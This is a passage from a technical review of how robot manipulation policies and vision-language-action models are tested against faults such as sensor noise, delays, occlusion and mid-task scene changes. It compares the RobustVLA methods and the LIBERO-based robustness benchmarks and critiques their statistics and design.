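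| All three faults from the start | −109.1 | 8% | −197.2 | 16% |
| Ordinary training, then each fault separately | −132.7 to −113.0 | 4.3% | −135.2 to −115.2 | 20.3% |
| Ordinary training, then faults added one by one | −171.8 to −118.9 | 28.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary training, then all three at once | −167.5 | 52% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the same randomisation ranges, randomising everything from the start gave the best learned policy after fast training and the worst after slow training. Josifovski and colleagues attribute this to exploration, which takes longer with a slower arm and is made harder still by heavy randomisation. Introducing the faults separately gave steadier results.

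They also conclude that adding faults one by one consistently did worse than no randomisation, but in their own scores, three of the six orders did better.

Each score comes from a single policy and 50 targets, and the researchers say they need more trials on the real arm to establish whether the differences are statistically significant. None of the policies trained throughout with latency alone, torque alone or noise alone, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Weak replication is common in this field. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning. Only 15 both isolated what was transferred and reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

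### Two methods called RobustVLA

The policies described so far were trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error). VLAs mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so randomising a simulator does not directly help them. Two unrelated papers from 2025 adapt the idea to VLAs. Both methods are called RobustVLA, and both are tested on LIBERO.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, perturb the recorded demonstrations and need no simulator for training. They corrupt the camera images or reword the instruction, but keep the demonstrated movement as the correct answer. They also alter the movement itself, by searching for the small error that the policy would fit worst. To decide which input perturbation to use next, they pick the one with the highest value of

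$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ measures how much perturbation $i$ increases the training error, $n$ is the number of training steps so far, and $n_i$ is how often the method has already used that perturbation. The first term favours harmful perturbations and the second favours neglected ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance.

The tests covered 17 perturbations, none of which was a delay. The table gives the average results for each type of perturbation for the original π0, π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations, and RobustVLA.

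| Perturbations | π0 | Random perturbations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Movements (5) | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Scene, including pushes (3) | 74.8% | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9% | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Training with random perturbations raised success on corrupted images but lowered it elsewhere, and overall it was slightly worse than no extra training. Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to a few easy perturbations. RobustVLA without its adaptive choice of perturbations averaged 69.3%, so that choice accounts for about half of the gain. Most of the improvement is against visual perturbations. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels, but only from 31.4% to 36.0% with random noise in the movements.

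Guo and colleagues also tested a real FR5 arm on four tasks, such as picking up a bowl and putting bread on a plate. They disturbed the motor calibration, interfered with the serial connection, added a neon light and stray objects, and passed spoken instructions through a speech recogniser. They added image noise in software. With 25 demonstrations per task and no perturbations, every method succeeded in all trials. Under perturbation, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

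Part of that gap reflects how little data π0 had. On the bowl task, π0's success under perturbation rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60% with 50 and 65% with 100. RobustVLA scored 92.5%, 92.5% and 95% with the same amounts of data. Each figure comes from 40 trials, which is enough to establish a large difference but not a low failure rate. Some baseline failures were also potentially dangerous. Grippers knocked bowls over, and the arm sometimes descended straight towards the table when shadows changed the apparent depth.

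Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, instead take a VLA that has already learned from demonstrations, OpenVLA-OFT, and train it further by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They start from an upper limit on how much reward a policy $\pi$ loses compared with an expert $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] \le O(H L_r L_f^H)\left(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \lambda\,\epsilon_s + \sigma\sqrt{d}\right)$$

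The first term in the large brackets is the policy's initial distance from the expert, and $\delta_i$ is how far training update $i$ moves it. The largest observation error, $\epsilon_s$, counts in proportion to $\lambda$, the policy's sensitivity to its inputs. The last term comes from random errors of size $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions of movement. Training cannot reduce those errors, but it can reduce $\lambda$ and $\delta_i$, so the method penalises both. (The paper calls the penalty on $\delta_i$ "smoothness", but it limits changes between versions of the policy, not jerky motion.)

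The factor in front depends on the number of steps $H$, the reward's sensitivity $L_r$, and $L_f$, the largest factor by which one step can magnify a deviation. If $L_f$ is 1.05 and a rollout has 200 steps, $L_f^H$ is about 17,000. The formula is therefore useful for choosing penalties, but not for predicting a success rate.

A second version, RobustVLA-C, adds a schedule similar to automatic domain randomisation. The schedule increases the noise when average success exceeds 80% and reduces it when success falls below 60%.

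Zhang and colleagues report much smaller gains than Guo and colleagues, partly because they started with a more robust model. They report 82.5% success across five image perturbations, compared with 80.8% for the best alternative, and 54.8% across three levels of movement noise, compared with 53.5%. With 50 rollouts per task, the difference for movement noise has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was in tests that combined image rotation with movement noise, where RobustVLA-C reached 82.1% and the best alternative 78.2%. Zhang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation.

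The noise levels in the two papers are not comparable. At a nominal movement-noise level of 0.1, π0 failed completely in Guo and colleagues' tests but succeeded in 77.5% of rollouts in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The papers may have used different noise shapes or units, or different versions of π0. A claim that a policy tolerates "noise of 0.1" therefore means little without the code that generated the noise.

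### Success inside the training ranges

A test that draws its faults from the training ranges measures how well the policy learned to handle the faults its engineers anticipated. But faults in real use may be stronger than those in the ranges, or of a kind the ranges leave out.

Guo and colleagues report that training did not include sudden pushes on the robot. RobustVLA raised success under pushes from 37.1% to 40.8%, a gain of 3.7 points, compared with an average of 14 points across all 17 perturbations. Pushes may be harder to resist than dead pixels, so the lack of training may not explain the whole gap, but the average would be a poor guide to performance under an unfamiliar fault. Guo and colleagues left pushes out of the hardware tests because the force could have damaged the arm.

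Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, separated the two uses of randomisation more carefully. They trained a simulated hand to turn a block, with random physical parameters and delay and noise in its commands. They then tested it in nine other simulator settings, some with every parameter at one end of its range and some with new faults: a block that occasionally stuck, slack in the motors, and wind. When the parameters were at the ends of their ranges, performance fell as faults were added, and it was worst with the faults missing from training.

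A test labelled "hard" may still stay inside the training ranges. *No More Blind Spots* (Gadde, Dugar and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-legged robot to walk over obstacles using depth cameras, and lists the training and test ranges side by side. Training included stairs with steps up to 20 cm high, and the hard test used steps of 20 to 30 cm. For ridges, training went up to 60 cm and the hard test covered 50 to 60 cm. A high score on the hard test would therefore show that the robot could climb steps higher than any it had trained on, but only that it could cross ridges near the top of its training range.

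Randomised training sometimes carries over to new conditions. Peng and colleagues taped a bag of crisps under their puck, which changed how it slid and made the contact less regular, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. But real hardware varies, even between copies of the same robot. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba ran one Rubik's Cube policy eight times on three robot hands with different amounts of wear and calibration error. The average number of successful rotations ranged from 4.3 to 20.3. A test on a single, freshly calibrated hand could have missed most of that variation.

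### Ranges that are too wide

Widening the ranges can close the gaps that narrow ones leave, but it can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose the delay could be anything from zero to one second, and the policy has no way to measure it. Moving slowly makes sense, because the arm may travel for a second before a correction takes effect. A policy that learned to do this would be needlessly slow on a robot with a delay of 30 ms. The problem is greater for methods that train on the worst versions of the simulator instead of the average. He and Xu judge that such caution is useful when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and otherwise wastes performance.

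The KUKA study provides the clearest evidence of harm, since full randomisation lowered the score from −129.1 to −197.2 after slow training. Josifovski and colleagues' explanation, that training failed to find a good policy, fits the results better than overcaution does. A cautious arm should reach its joint limits less often, but this one reached them in 16% of rollouts, compared with 10% without randomisation.

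With automatic domain randomisation, wider ranges seem to help at first and then stop helping. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba tested policies from different stages of three training runs, each for 20 episodes on a real hand. In one run, the average number of successful block rotations rose from 1.55 to 3.35 as the ranges grew, then to 3.95, though the second rise could easily be chance. In another it stayed level, at 3.75 and then 3.70. In the third it rose from 1.90 to 3.15 and then fell to 2.55, though that fall could also be chance. Three existing policies for the harder Rubik's Cube task showed no such plateau. The policy with the widest ranges averaged 26.8 rotations, and the one with the narrowest averaged 3.8.

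Engineers can also choose the ranges by testing how well the resulting policies perform. Vuong and colleagues repeatedly trained policies in one simulator, scored them in a second simulator that stood in for the real world, and used the scores to adjust the ranges. Compared with untuned default ranges, this improved performance by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The gain over an experienced engineer's choice might be smaller. If real-world scores guide the choice of ranges, a fair evaluation needs conditions that were not used in making that choice.

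Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba offer a way to decide when to stop widening the randomisation ranges without new robot trials for each policy. Alongside the policy, they train a second network in the same randomised simulators to predict how the hand and block will move next. They measure its prediction error on about 500 recordings from real hands. In the run where performance fell from 3.15 to 2.55 rotations, the prediction error rose from 59.0 to 63.0, even though the ranges were still growing. The method can only detect mismatches that appear in the recordings.

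## One fault at a time: controlled tests in simulation

A randomised simulator varies many settings at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a rollout to fail. Controlled tests on LIBERO avoid this by adding one fault at a time.

### How LIBERO-MOR works

For LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues ran their 22 perturbations at three strengths each on 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed rollouts per model. They tested seven VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.7, UniVLA, AVA-VLA, TBD-VLA and CogACT.

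The settings range from barely noticeable to severe. The mildest image noise typically shifts a pixel's brightness by about 3 levels out of 255, and the strongest by about 13. The mask is a polygon in a random place, so even when it covers 40% of the view it may not hide the soup tin. At the strongest setting, the error in the hand's reported position has a standard deviation of 5 cm, which is most of the width of a tin. LIBERO runs 20 control steps a second, so commands that arrive one, three or five steps late are delayed by 50, 150 or 250 milliseconds.

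The models also differ in how well they do without any fault, from 79% for UniVLA to 97% for π0.5. Chen and colleagues therefore report relative robustness, the share of its clean success rate that a model keeps under perturbation:

$$RR = \frac{SR_{\text{perturbed}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}$$

For π0.5, this is 62.68/97.00 = 64.6%, the highest of the seven. The lowest is UniVLA's 50.2%.

Policies with similar ratios of perturbed to clean success can still differ in how often they succeed under perturbation, which matters to the robot's owner. AVA-VLA keeps 52.3% of its clean success, hardly more than UniVLA, but it completes 49.7% of the perturbed rollouts, compared with 39.7% for UniVLA. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the clean and perturbed success rates next to the ratio.

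### Which faults do the most damage

The table gives relative robustness for five of the most informative faults, averaged over the three strengths. The middle column is the average of the seven models.

| Fault | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over part of the view | 32.7% | 22.8% (UniVLA) | 44.2% (π0.5) |
| Noise in the hand's position | 39.1% | 29.3% (AVA-VLA) | 50.7% (π0.5) |
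| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3% (UniVLA) | 68.6% (TBD-VLA) |
| Late commands | 47.7% | 42.3% (OpenVLA-OFT) | 58.8% (π0.5) |
| Distracting clauses added to the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4% (OpenVLA-OFT) | 71.7% (π0.5) |

Models kept far more of their success when commands went missing (70.2%), when objects had unusual weight or friction (69.7%) and when extra objects stood on the table (78.0%).

Late commands did more harm than missing ones in every model, probably because the policy can make up for a missing command after its next observation, whereas a constant delay affects every movement, including the closing of the gripper. The comparison depends on the settings, since Chen and colleagues dropped at most 20% of the commands.

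All seven models score fairly close to the average under masks and late commands, but almost none do under motion blur or distracting clauses. When Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to the original instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.5% of rollouts and AVA-VLA in 1.5%, while the other five models kept 60% to 73% of their clean success. One such weakness can noticeably change a model's overall score. GR00T and AVA-VLA both succeed in 95% of clean rollouts, but GR00T scores 7.7 points higher under perturbation, and distracting clauses, one of the 22 faults, account for 2.8 of those points.

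A repair for one input may not help with the others. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, a method that paints over the parts of an image that distract a policy. It raised π0's success by an average of 4.0 points under image faults but did not improve it under faults in movements, instructions or the scene.

### The shape of a severity curve

A severity curve plots success against the strength of a fault. Two curves with nearly the same average can require very different precautions, as the first two rows of this table show.

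| Model and fault | Mild | Medium | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA, vague instruction | 38.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 38.8% |
| TBD-VLA, missing joint and hand readings | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 36.0% |
| π0.5, late commands | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% | 57.0% |
| π0.5, motion blur | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| UniVLA, motion blur | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

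TBD-VLA does poorly whether an instruction is slightly or very vague. It copes with occasional gaps in its joint and hand readings but fails almost completely when it gets no readings at all, so an engineer could let it run through brief gaps and stop it when the readings disappear. Limiting motion blur, for example with a slower arm or a faster shutter, would help π0.5 but not UniVLA, which already fails at the mildest blur tested.

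The mild, medium and strong settings sometimes differ in kind as well as degree. In the test for missing readings, the mild setting replaces 10% of readings with the previous value, the medium setting replaces half with zero, and the strong setting replaces all of them with zero. The drop in performance from mild to medium therefore combines the effects of more missing readings and a different replacement method.

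Few people would notice the mildest JPEG compression (quality 90) or image noise (1%) tested, yet they cut π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5% and 74.0% respectively. Across six of the seven models, the compression alone lowered success by 22.5 to 34 points. Even more oddly, π0.5's success rose from 75.5% with one extra object to 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. Chen and colleagues point out that chance and incidental benefits can produce small reversals, but this one is about five standard errors in size.

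When unrelated and nearly harmless faults all reduce success by a similar amount, the perturbed rollouts may differ from the clean ones in some way other than the fault. Running the perturbation code with every strength set to zero would be a simple check. If such a difference lowers success, relative robustness is too low for every model. For instance, with the 1% noise result as the reference, π0.5 would keep 85% of its success instead of 65%. Comparisons between strong and mild versions of the same fault would be less affected.

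### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, most of which alter the scene or the robot's set-up before the task begins. The table shows the models' unweighted average drop in success rate, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
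|---|---|---|---|
| Position or angle of the scene camera | 62.1 | 19.1 (π0-fast) | 90.9 (UniVLA) |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60.1 | 44.9 (UniVLA) | 87.6 (π0) |
| Blur, fog and other image distortions | 39.8 | 9.7 (π0-fast) | 70.3 (Nora) |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 29.7 | 15.2 (π0-fast) | 60.9 (UniVLA) |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites) | 72.1 (OpenVLA) |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0 (OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites) | 49.7 (OpenVLA) |
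| Background textures | 23.1 | 2.8 (OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera) | 64.6 (WorldVLA) |

Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT or build on it, so the averages give that design extra weight. Still, every model did much worse from a different starting pose. π0, for example, fell from 94.2% to 6.6%.

Whether a policy also uses a camera on the robot's wrist explains much of the variation in the camera results. The benchmark moves only the camera that views the whole scene, so the wrist camera keeps its usual view of the gripper. When the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points, while a version that Fei and colleagues trained without the wrist camera lost 78.5.

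The lighting results add to the doubt about LIBERO-MOR's mild settings. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites lost only 6.0 points to changed lighting in LIBERO-Plus, while a version trained on the same number of suites lost 24 points at LIBERO-MOR's mildest brightness setting.

### When an unchanged score means an unused input

Rewording the instructions reduced performance only slightly, even though the new versions were often long or indirect. One replaced "plate" with a "flat surface used for holding food". Fei and colleagues considered whether the models understood such sentences, picked out familiar keywords, or hardly used the instructions at all.

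When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO-Object stayed about the same, and a significant drop was reported only on LIBERO-Long. When the instruction was changed to name another object in the scene, and the success check was changed to match, success fell almost to zero. For example, when the instruction asked for butter in the basket, the robot still fetched the alphabet soup. The model seemed robust to wording on these tasks because it was ignoring the words.

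LIBERO's design makes this possible. Each LIBERO-Object task has its own arrangement of groceries, so a policy can recognise the task from the image. In LIBERO-Goal, only the goal changes, so the image cannot identify the task. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 53.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 99.0% on LIBERO-Object. Fei and colleagues' broader conclusion that almost all the models ignore instructions therefore seems too strong. The models use language more when they cannot identify the task from the scene, and they are then less robust to rewording. The problem has persisted in newer models, though. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the tabletop layout fixed while changing the instruction's meaning, and found that leading VLAs with over 95% success on standard benchmarks still largely ignore their instructions. It also found deficits in π0.5's understanding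 of language.

If a fault leaves the score unchanged, the policy may be coping with the fault or may never have used the affected input. Removing the input helps to show which. Fei and colleagues also blacked out camera images. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was black, but three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts when only the scene camera was black. Much of their tolerance of changed lighting therefore comes from the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less.

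Removal tests can also mislead, because an input that a policy doesn't need can still disrupt it. OpenVLA-OFT completes some tasks without an instruction, yet in LIBERO-MOR an extra clause in the instruction makes it fail almost every time. Similarly, GR00T succeeded in 64.5% of rollouts when zeros replaced all readings of joints and hand position, but in only 16.5% with the strongest noise in the hand's position. Perhaps it ignores zeros but acts on plausible values. Chen and colleagues also list the noise as a change to the robot's "state" and the missing readings as a "sensor" fault, so the noise may affect more than the numbers the policy receives. A thorough test would remove each input, corrupt it, and change it in a way that requires different behaviour.

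### Severity scales, weights and outcomes

Whether one kind of fault is worse than another depends on how strong the tester makes each one. Guo and colleagues conclude that VLAs are most fragile to errors in their movements. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at a noise level of 0.05, and it failed completely at 0.1. In LIBERO-MOR, however, movement faults are the second least harmful of the five groups, and π0.5 still succeeds in 68.5% of rollouts with noise of 0.1. The two studies used different models and noise, and they also compared movement errors with different sets of other faults. Guo and colleagues put every kind of fault on a common scale, as a percentage of the largest value allowed, but a 5% error in every movement and a 5% change in pixel brightness are not equally hard for a robot to handle.

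The camera tests show the same problem. LIBERO-MOR moves the camera by at most 5 cm and 15 degrees, whereas LIBERO-Plus moves it up to twice as far from the scene and swings it by up to 75 degrees. What appears to be the same published version of UniVLA had a success rate of 24.5% at LIBERO-MOR's strongest camera setting and 4.3% in LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-Plus calls its changes modest, but swinging a camera by 75 degrees practically makes it a new installation. Neither benchmark bases its levels on faults recorded on working robots.

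LIBERO-Plus also grades tasks from Level 1 to Level 5 in difficulty by counting how many of four models solved them, so the average success rate of those four models necessarily falls with each level. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, but the final 10,030 tasks therefore overstate how often such changes cause failure.

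The overall score also depends on the choice of equal weights. Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 faults concern vision and only two concern the scene. A buyer whose robots have poor camera images might care only about the vision faults, and on those π0.5 drops from first place to fourth, behind TBD-VLA, CogACT and GR00T. Chen and colleagues defend equal weights as a transparent basis for comparison and publish separate results so that readers can apply their own. This is a reasonable answer to differences in how often faults occur, but it doesn't address how much harm they cause. Extra objects on the table are the mildest fault in LIBERO-MOR by success rate, but they also give the arm more things to hit, and Fei and colleagues show a rollout in which it collides with one.

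The tests with vague instructions also penalise a robot for asking for help. Chen and colleagues delete words that describe the object or its location but keep the original goal. A robot that asked which of two bowls to move, and waited for an answer, would therefore fail.

Real faults can also occur together. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under every pair of six kinds of change, with 2,000 rollouts per pair. The policy succeeded in 85.75% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If the two changes had acted independently, it would have succeeded about half the time with both, but it succeeded only 37.7% of the time. Interactions were statistically significant in 12 of the 15 pairs. Results for single faults are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a policy will perform when faults occur together.

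All of these results come from one simulator and one kind of arm. The version of *LIBERO-Plus* published at the computer-vision conference CVPR (2026) adds a small test with a real robot that picks up cookies. The robot succeeded in 66.7% of trials without a perturbation, and in between 26.7% and 46.7% with one. New backgrounds lowered success the least in simulation, but on the real robot they tied with moved cameras for the largest drop. A new starting pose was among the worst changes in simulation and among the mildest on the real robot, which Fei and colleagues attribute to varied training data. Every success rate for a single perturbation strength is a multiple of 20%, which suggests only five trials each, so the order on the real robot could easily be due to chance. The test confirms that such changes can lower a real robot's success rate, but it cannot validate the simulated ranking.

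### A critique of the benchmarks underneath

Jiang and colleagues question what any LIBERO score measures. They checked five manipulation benchmarks for four weaknesses: high scores that a policy can reach by a shortcut, reported gains no larger than chance would produce, policies adapted to the particular test, and high scores that only reflect training data close to the test. LIBERO and CALVIN, both older benchmarks, each had several of these problems.

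The shortcut test used the small model without a language component on LIBERO. The model received a task number instead of an instruction and looked up what it had learned for that task. It averaged 97.6%, or 95.1% when its best version was not chosen using the test itself. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a high score alone is not evidence of general ability, though a capable policy will also score highly. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with much more varied objects and scenes, the same design reached only 60.4%, compared with 95.8% for the best published policy.

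For the second weakness, Jiang and colleagues asked how many claims of a new record could be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages. On LIBERO, only 19.8% could. The others may still be true, but the averages are not enough to show that they are significant. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 1,950 of 2,000 rollouts and a new one in 1,960. The gain is convincing if the new policy fixed ten failures and introduced none, but it could easily be chance if the new policy fixed 50 and introduced 40. The averages are the same in both cases, so Jiang and colleagues want researchers to publish the outcome of every rollout.

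Jiang and colleagues also tested for overfitting and found that three policies had not merely adapted to LIBERO's official starting states. When they drew new starting states from LIBERO's own generator and ran each policy 10,000 times, success changed by less than one percentage point. They also tested CALVIN, which asks a robot to complete five instructions in a row. Its test always puts the blocks in the same places, although the training data varies their positions. When they varied the positions within the training range, a VLA called X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 instructions instead of 4.17.

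This distinction matters for LIBERO-Plus. Jiang and colleagues note that if a policy has only seen the scene from one camera position, its failure after the camera moves may reflect weak generalisation instead of overfitting to the benchmark. The two problems may need different remedies. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful rollouts with changes similar to those in their test. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With new starting poses, which the extra training left out, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

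That improvement also shows how a robustness benchmark can develop the same weakness as LIBERO. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the high score is weak evidence of how the policy would perform with a camera somewhere else entirely. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the risk on SimplerEnv, a benchmark that doesn't restrict training data. Four tiny policies, each trained on 120 demonstrations recorded right beside the test positions, together succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a much larger model with broad training.

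Chen and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to look beyond clean scores. They plan to release the result of every rollout, which would allow the significance tests that Jiang and colleagues ask for. They also accept that their study needs more seeds, combined faults, other robots and hardware experiments. But LIBERO-MOR keeps the original 40 tasks, so it lacks the wider variety of objects and scenes that Jiang and colleagues consider necessary.

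## Faults that strike during the task: occlusion, stale images and changed scenes

LIBERO-Plus makes most of its changes before the robot moves. In a kitchen or a warehouse, problems often start during the task, such as when someone nudges a soup tin while the gripper is reaching for it, or a sleeve covers the camera just before the grasp.

A fault that strikes late in a task can be harder to handle because the robot is already acting on the old scene. The arm is moving, the rest of the action chunk is queued, and some policies also keep a memory of earlier images. But a late fault also leaves less of the task to finish. If the lights go out when the gripper is already around the tin, the robot has only the last part of the task to do in the dark.

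### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test changes one fact, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a robot arm should follow a tin to a new position but ignore a new tablecloth.

The success rate often doesn't show whether the robot responded correctly. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to grasp a bottle by its body instead of its cap. A lower success rate shows that the new wording disrupted the policy, but not whether the gripper went for the body. Tests are more informative if they record where the gripper closes or which object it touches.

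To isolate the effect of a mid-task change, the robot's movements before it must also be the same, because two rollouts can otherwise drift apart and end differently for unrelated reasons. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, record a rollout without a change, repeat exactly the same movements in a second rollout until the gripper comes within 18 cm of the relevant object, then change one thing and let the policy continue. They ran 8,000 such pairs for each of 14 policies, with eight kinds of change. Every policy's success rate fell, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and moving the target caused the largest drop for 11 of them. The best policy, a VLA called MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed in 1,336 of the 6,427 cases it had solved without the change, but solved 264 that it had failed without it.

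A loss measured this way combines the difficulty of the changed scene with the effect of meeting it halfway. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, separates the two with a third run on CALVIN's chains of five instructions. In that run, the change is already there when the affected instruction begins, after the same movements in the earlier instructions. For success rates $S$,

$$S_{\text{mid}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{mid}} - S_{\text{start}})$$

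The first bracket is the cost of the changed scene and the second is the effect of the timing. Across ten policies, success on the affected instruction averaged 69.9% without a change, 60.5% with the change there from the start, and 63.0% when it arrived mid-motion. (These figures understate the harm. Depending on the policy, the change took effect in only 45% to 81% of cases, and the others kept their undisturbed results.)

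On average, a change was slightly less harmful mid-task than from the start, and the difference came from changes in what the robot sees, such as a moved camera, image noise or new lighting. Where these took effect, they were 5.4 points less harmful mid-motion than from the start (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). For physical changes, such as a moved target, an obstacle or a push on the arm, timing made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, interval −2.2 to 0.9). Progress already made may explain this, because a half-finished reach is still useful after the camera moves but not after the target moves. To check this, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the view changed. All ten policies then did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than when they carried on.

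Revising the instruction was the only change that did more harm mid-motion, by 9.4 points in a small exploratory sample. This is presumably because progress towards the old goal helps little with the new one.

The change also hurt performance on the next instruction. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, the change made it 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one. LIBERO's rollouts end at the first success, so they would not show this effect.

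### Hidden objects and remembered positions

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests policies on incomplete, outdated or contradictory camera images. It covers three VLAs and three world-action models in about 196,000 simulated rollouts, with ten rollouts for every combination of task and condition. One group of tests masks 25% to 100% of the target object, or hides the object only during certain phases of the task. Another does the same to the object's destination. A third hides the gripper, or the places where the gripper meets the object and the object meets its destination.

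| Policy | Nothing hidden | Target object | Destination | Gripper or contact areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 91.3% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 71.6% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 47.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 69.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 84.7% | 96.8% | 70.4% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 69.1% |

Masking the target lowered scores by 4 to 12 points, while masking the gripper or contact areas lowered them by 21 to 81. Masking the gripper lowered every policy's score the most. LIBERO-MOR's randomly placed masks can also cover the gripper, which may be one reason they were so harmful.

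The averages for hidden targets cover only eight settings, some of them with light masks. π0.5 lost 3.8 points on average, so even if its whole loss came from one setting, it would still have succeeded in about two-thirds of rollouts there.

A robot that picks up a hidden tin may have seen it before the mask appeared, or may be using whatever remains visible. But a policy can also learn the target's usual place in LIBERO and go there without looking. Such a policy would do very well with a hidden target, so *LIBERO-VPro* treats these scores as diagnostic and does not count a high one as proof of robustness.

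*LIBERO-VPro* also tested policies with the target moved and a different object in its usual place. Success fell to between 4% and 22%, and the gripper often touched only the wrong object. When the extra object merely resembled the target in colour, shape, category or use, success usually stayed above 85%. The policies could evidently cope with a similar object elsewhere on the table, but not with a different object in the target's usual place.

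In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five grocery tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the target and another object, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved target in 42 of 200 rollouts.

They then kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. As in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT still went to the original target's usual place, and so did two other models. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes. These models used the instruction, but mainly to select a position learned in training.

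π0.5 could nevertheless locate the moved object in the image. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed this by blocking parts of the network. With a stricter count that excluded ambiguous grasps, the intact model reached the moved target in 29 of 200 rollouts. When they stopped the instruction from influencing how the model processed the image, that number fell to zero. When they instead blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movements, it rose to 64. Blocking the direct route in the original scenes did almost no harm, with 199 successful reaches out of 200, so a standard test would never have revealed the conflict. Strengthening the first route and weakening the second, without retraining, raised π0.5's task success with moved targets from 16.6% to 40.8%.

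Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that π0.5 depends more on the scene than on the instruction. They wrote 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes. π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of rollouts and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Many of the new instructions name objects that were never targets in training, so the model had not learned a position to associate with those names, which may explain part of the disagreement about π0.5. In one group of tasks, removing the original target from the scene raised the average success of three models from 20% to 40%.

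Memorised positions don't explain everything, though. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* hides the target by placing an object between it and the scene camera. When the object stayed there, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 66% of rollouts and a version without a wrist camera in 2%. When the object went away again, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% and the version without a wrist camera in 68%. A policy that only replayed a memorised motion would not need a second camera. Perhaps the obstruction made the scene too unfamiliar to trigger the usual motion, while a mask drawn over the tin did not.

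Policies also fail when a change in the scene requires a different plan. *LIBERO-VPro* closed containers that are normally open and turned objects over, so that the robot had to open or reorient something first. Success fell to between 37% and 46%. It was between 71% and 95% when the images were unclear but the container was in fact open or the object upright, as normal. A policy that never checks whether a container is open would produce this pattern.

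### Stale and missing cameras

A stale image shows the scene as it was earlier, though it may still be sharp. *LIBERO-VPro* kept one camera current and made the other stale by delaying its images by one of three fixed amounts, freezing them or replaying older ones. Separate tests removed one camera, and some of these replaced its view with a constant image or a copy of the other camera's view. The table gives success rates by camera.

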